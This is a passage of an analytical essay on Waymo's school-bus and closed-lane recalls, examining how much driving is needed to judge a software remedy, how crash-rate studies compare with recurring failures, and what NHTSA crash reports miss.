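After the first repairs had failed, Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo's monitoring had missed it, and if it was new, Waymo could not have predicted it from miles driven with earlier software. Waymo's filing supports the second explanation, so the more than 100 million miles it had recorded by then were weak evidence of how the September software would behave around school buses.

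### Operating limits as temporary repairs

Waymo has relied on operating limits while it works on software. It took only hours to restrict driving near likely floods, and it has taken its cars off freeways more than once. These limits work even if nobody understands the cause of the failure, but they are easier to apply to freeways than to floods, because freeways are marked on a map and floods are hard to predict.

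School buses would have been easy to avoid because they run at known times. The Austin schools wanted Waymo to stop driving during those hours. Koopman's alternatives were to put safety drivers in the cars or to use the software that tracks school buses to route cars away from them. As far as Koopman knows, Waymo did neither. Stopping for a few hours a day in one city would have meant fewer rides for Waymo, but it would have prevented the later Austin violations during those hours, whatever their cause.

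An operating limit also stops evidence about the repair from accumulating. While the cars are off the freeway, a month without a closed-lane incident is not evidence that the repair works. Waymo's tests with specialists behind the wheel can still provide that evidence, because the specialists can take over before a mistake becomes dangerous. Those tests should include many real and staged lane closures, which are rare in ordinary freeway driving.

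### How much driving it takes to judge a repair

The 13 incidents happened over about six months of freeway service, or about one every 14 days. If they were independent, then by the rule of three, Waymo would have needed roughly six weeks without another incident to have good evidence that its June remedy had reduced the rate.

They were probably not independent. Five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, so several cars may have met the same closure. It is safer to count three episodes, or one every two months. On that count, the clean period needs to last about six months:

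| How the incidents are counted | Average gap | Clean period needed | Chance that a useless remedy has 98 clean days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 separate incidents | 14 days | 6 weeks | 0.1% |
| 3 episodes | 61 days | 6 months | 20% |

The last column uses 98 days because freeway driving resumed on 25 June and the incidents in the November recall began on 1 October. If no incidents occurred in between, the remedy appeared to work for more than three months before incidents resumed. The remedy may have helped with some closures, but a team that counted each car separately would have been far too confident in it.

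These figures are only a rough guide. Waymo's freeway service grew during the period, and the company restricted freeway driving for part of it. The filings also mention "other events" in May without giving a number. The right measure of exposure is the number of closures the cars encountered, which Waymo has not published.

The same gap makes the school-bus figures hard to interpret. A majority of the incidents came after the remedy, but the periods before and after it differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the remedy. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the later period contains about 35 school weeks, and a slim majority would mean that incidents per week had fallen to about a quarter of their earlier level while the fleet was driving roughly twice as far. If the count stopped in mid-January, the later period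 contains only about six school weeks, and incidents per week had risen.

In both cases the failure continued after Waymo called its fixes sufficient, but only the second case would suggest that they were useless. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential.

The date of an incident also doesn't reliably show which software the car was running, because Waymo installed the update gradually. On 14 November, one car might have had it and another might not. NHTSA asked for the software version in use at each incident and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With both, the regulator can compare failures per encounter for the old and new software, and judge whether there were enough encounters without a failure to be meaningful evidence.

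Those numbers would also help settle a disagreement about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. According to BGR, Waymo says the November update made its cars better than people around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars had been perhaps ten times worse than people. In the Austin video, five other vehicles passed the same bus, so people break this rule too, but one stop isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

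### A low crash rate and a recurring failure

In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and were not significantly worse in any of the study's 11 crash types. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but the outside insurance study from July 2026 also found a large reduction. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

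The study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets it covered, but it provides no evidence about the failures in these recalls. It ends seven months before the release that caused the school-bus defect and about ten months before Waymo's freeway service began. It also counts only crashes, so its data wouldn't include a car that passed a school bus or entered a closed lane without hitting anything.

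A recurring failure can double a fleet's serious-injury rate and still leave it far below the human rate. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November happened over 40 days. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 23 million miles in that time, or about 2 million miles per incident. If 1 in 50 such incidents eventually caused a serious injury, they would add about 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles. That would double Waymo's reported rate, but the total would still be about 90% below the human rate of 0.21.

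The 1 in 50 figure is invented, and the true share could be much lower. Waymo has reported no collisions in any of the closed-lane or school-bus incidents in these recalls, and says its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But the average also doesn't show who is at risk. Passengers gain most of the benefit of a low crash rate, while these failures mainly endanger road workers and children getting off a bus.

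The lower injury rate would be a good argument for accepting these failures only if Waymo had to accept them to keep its cars on the road. It doesn't, because it can keep most of the benefit by avoiding freeways or bus hours while it works on a repair. It is now avoiding freeways, and says it still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

### What crash reports capture and miss

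NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA learns of serious collisions quickly. After a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order also covers some very minor contacts. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of a collision in Emeryville, California, with a listed speed of 1 mph. The public version hides the exact date and road names.

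The order does not cover traffic violations that do not result in a crash. NHTSA recognised this in its letter to Waymo by asking separately for video of school-bus incidents that were "not reportable". When NHTSA opened that investigation, it listed no reports from the manufacturer and one from the media. The public record of these violations therefore depends heavily on outside observers. Koopman explains that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on bystanders. A city with no cameras and no reports may have as many violations as a city with cameras.

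Recall filings do describe failures without a crash, but only after the company has decided that there is a defect. The delay varied a great deal:

| Failure | First incident named | Recall report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 16 days |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 67 days |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 79 days |
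| Police directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 195 days |

Waymo often updated its software before filing a recall report. It had finished installing the updates for school buses and police-directed traffic by the time those reports appeared. For the police case, AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in filing to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. During that delay, other companies with similar software and the cities where the cars were driving could not learn from the failure.

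The crash reports also don't record how many miles the fleet drove or how often it met a particular hazard. Researchers can get the mileage from Waymo, which is enough to compare crash rates. To judge a fix to how the cars behave around school buses, they would also need the number of school buses the cars met and a report of every violation, including those no camera recorded.
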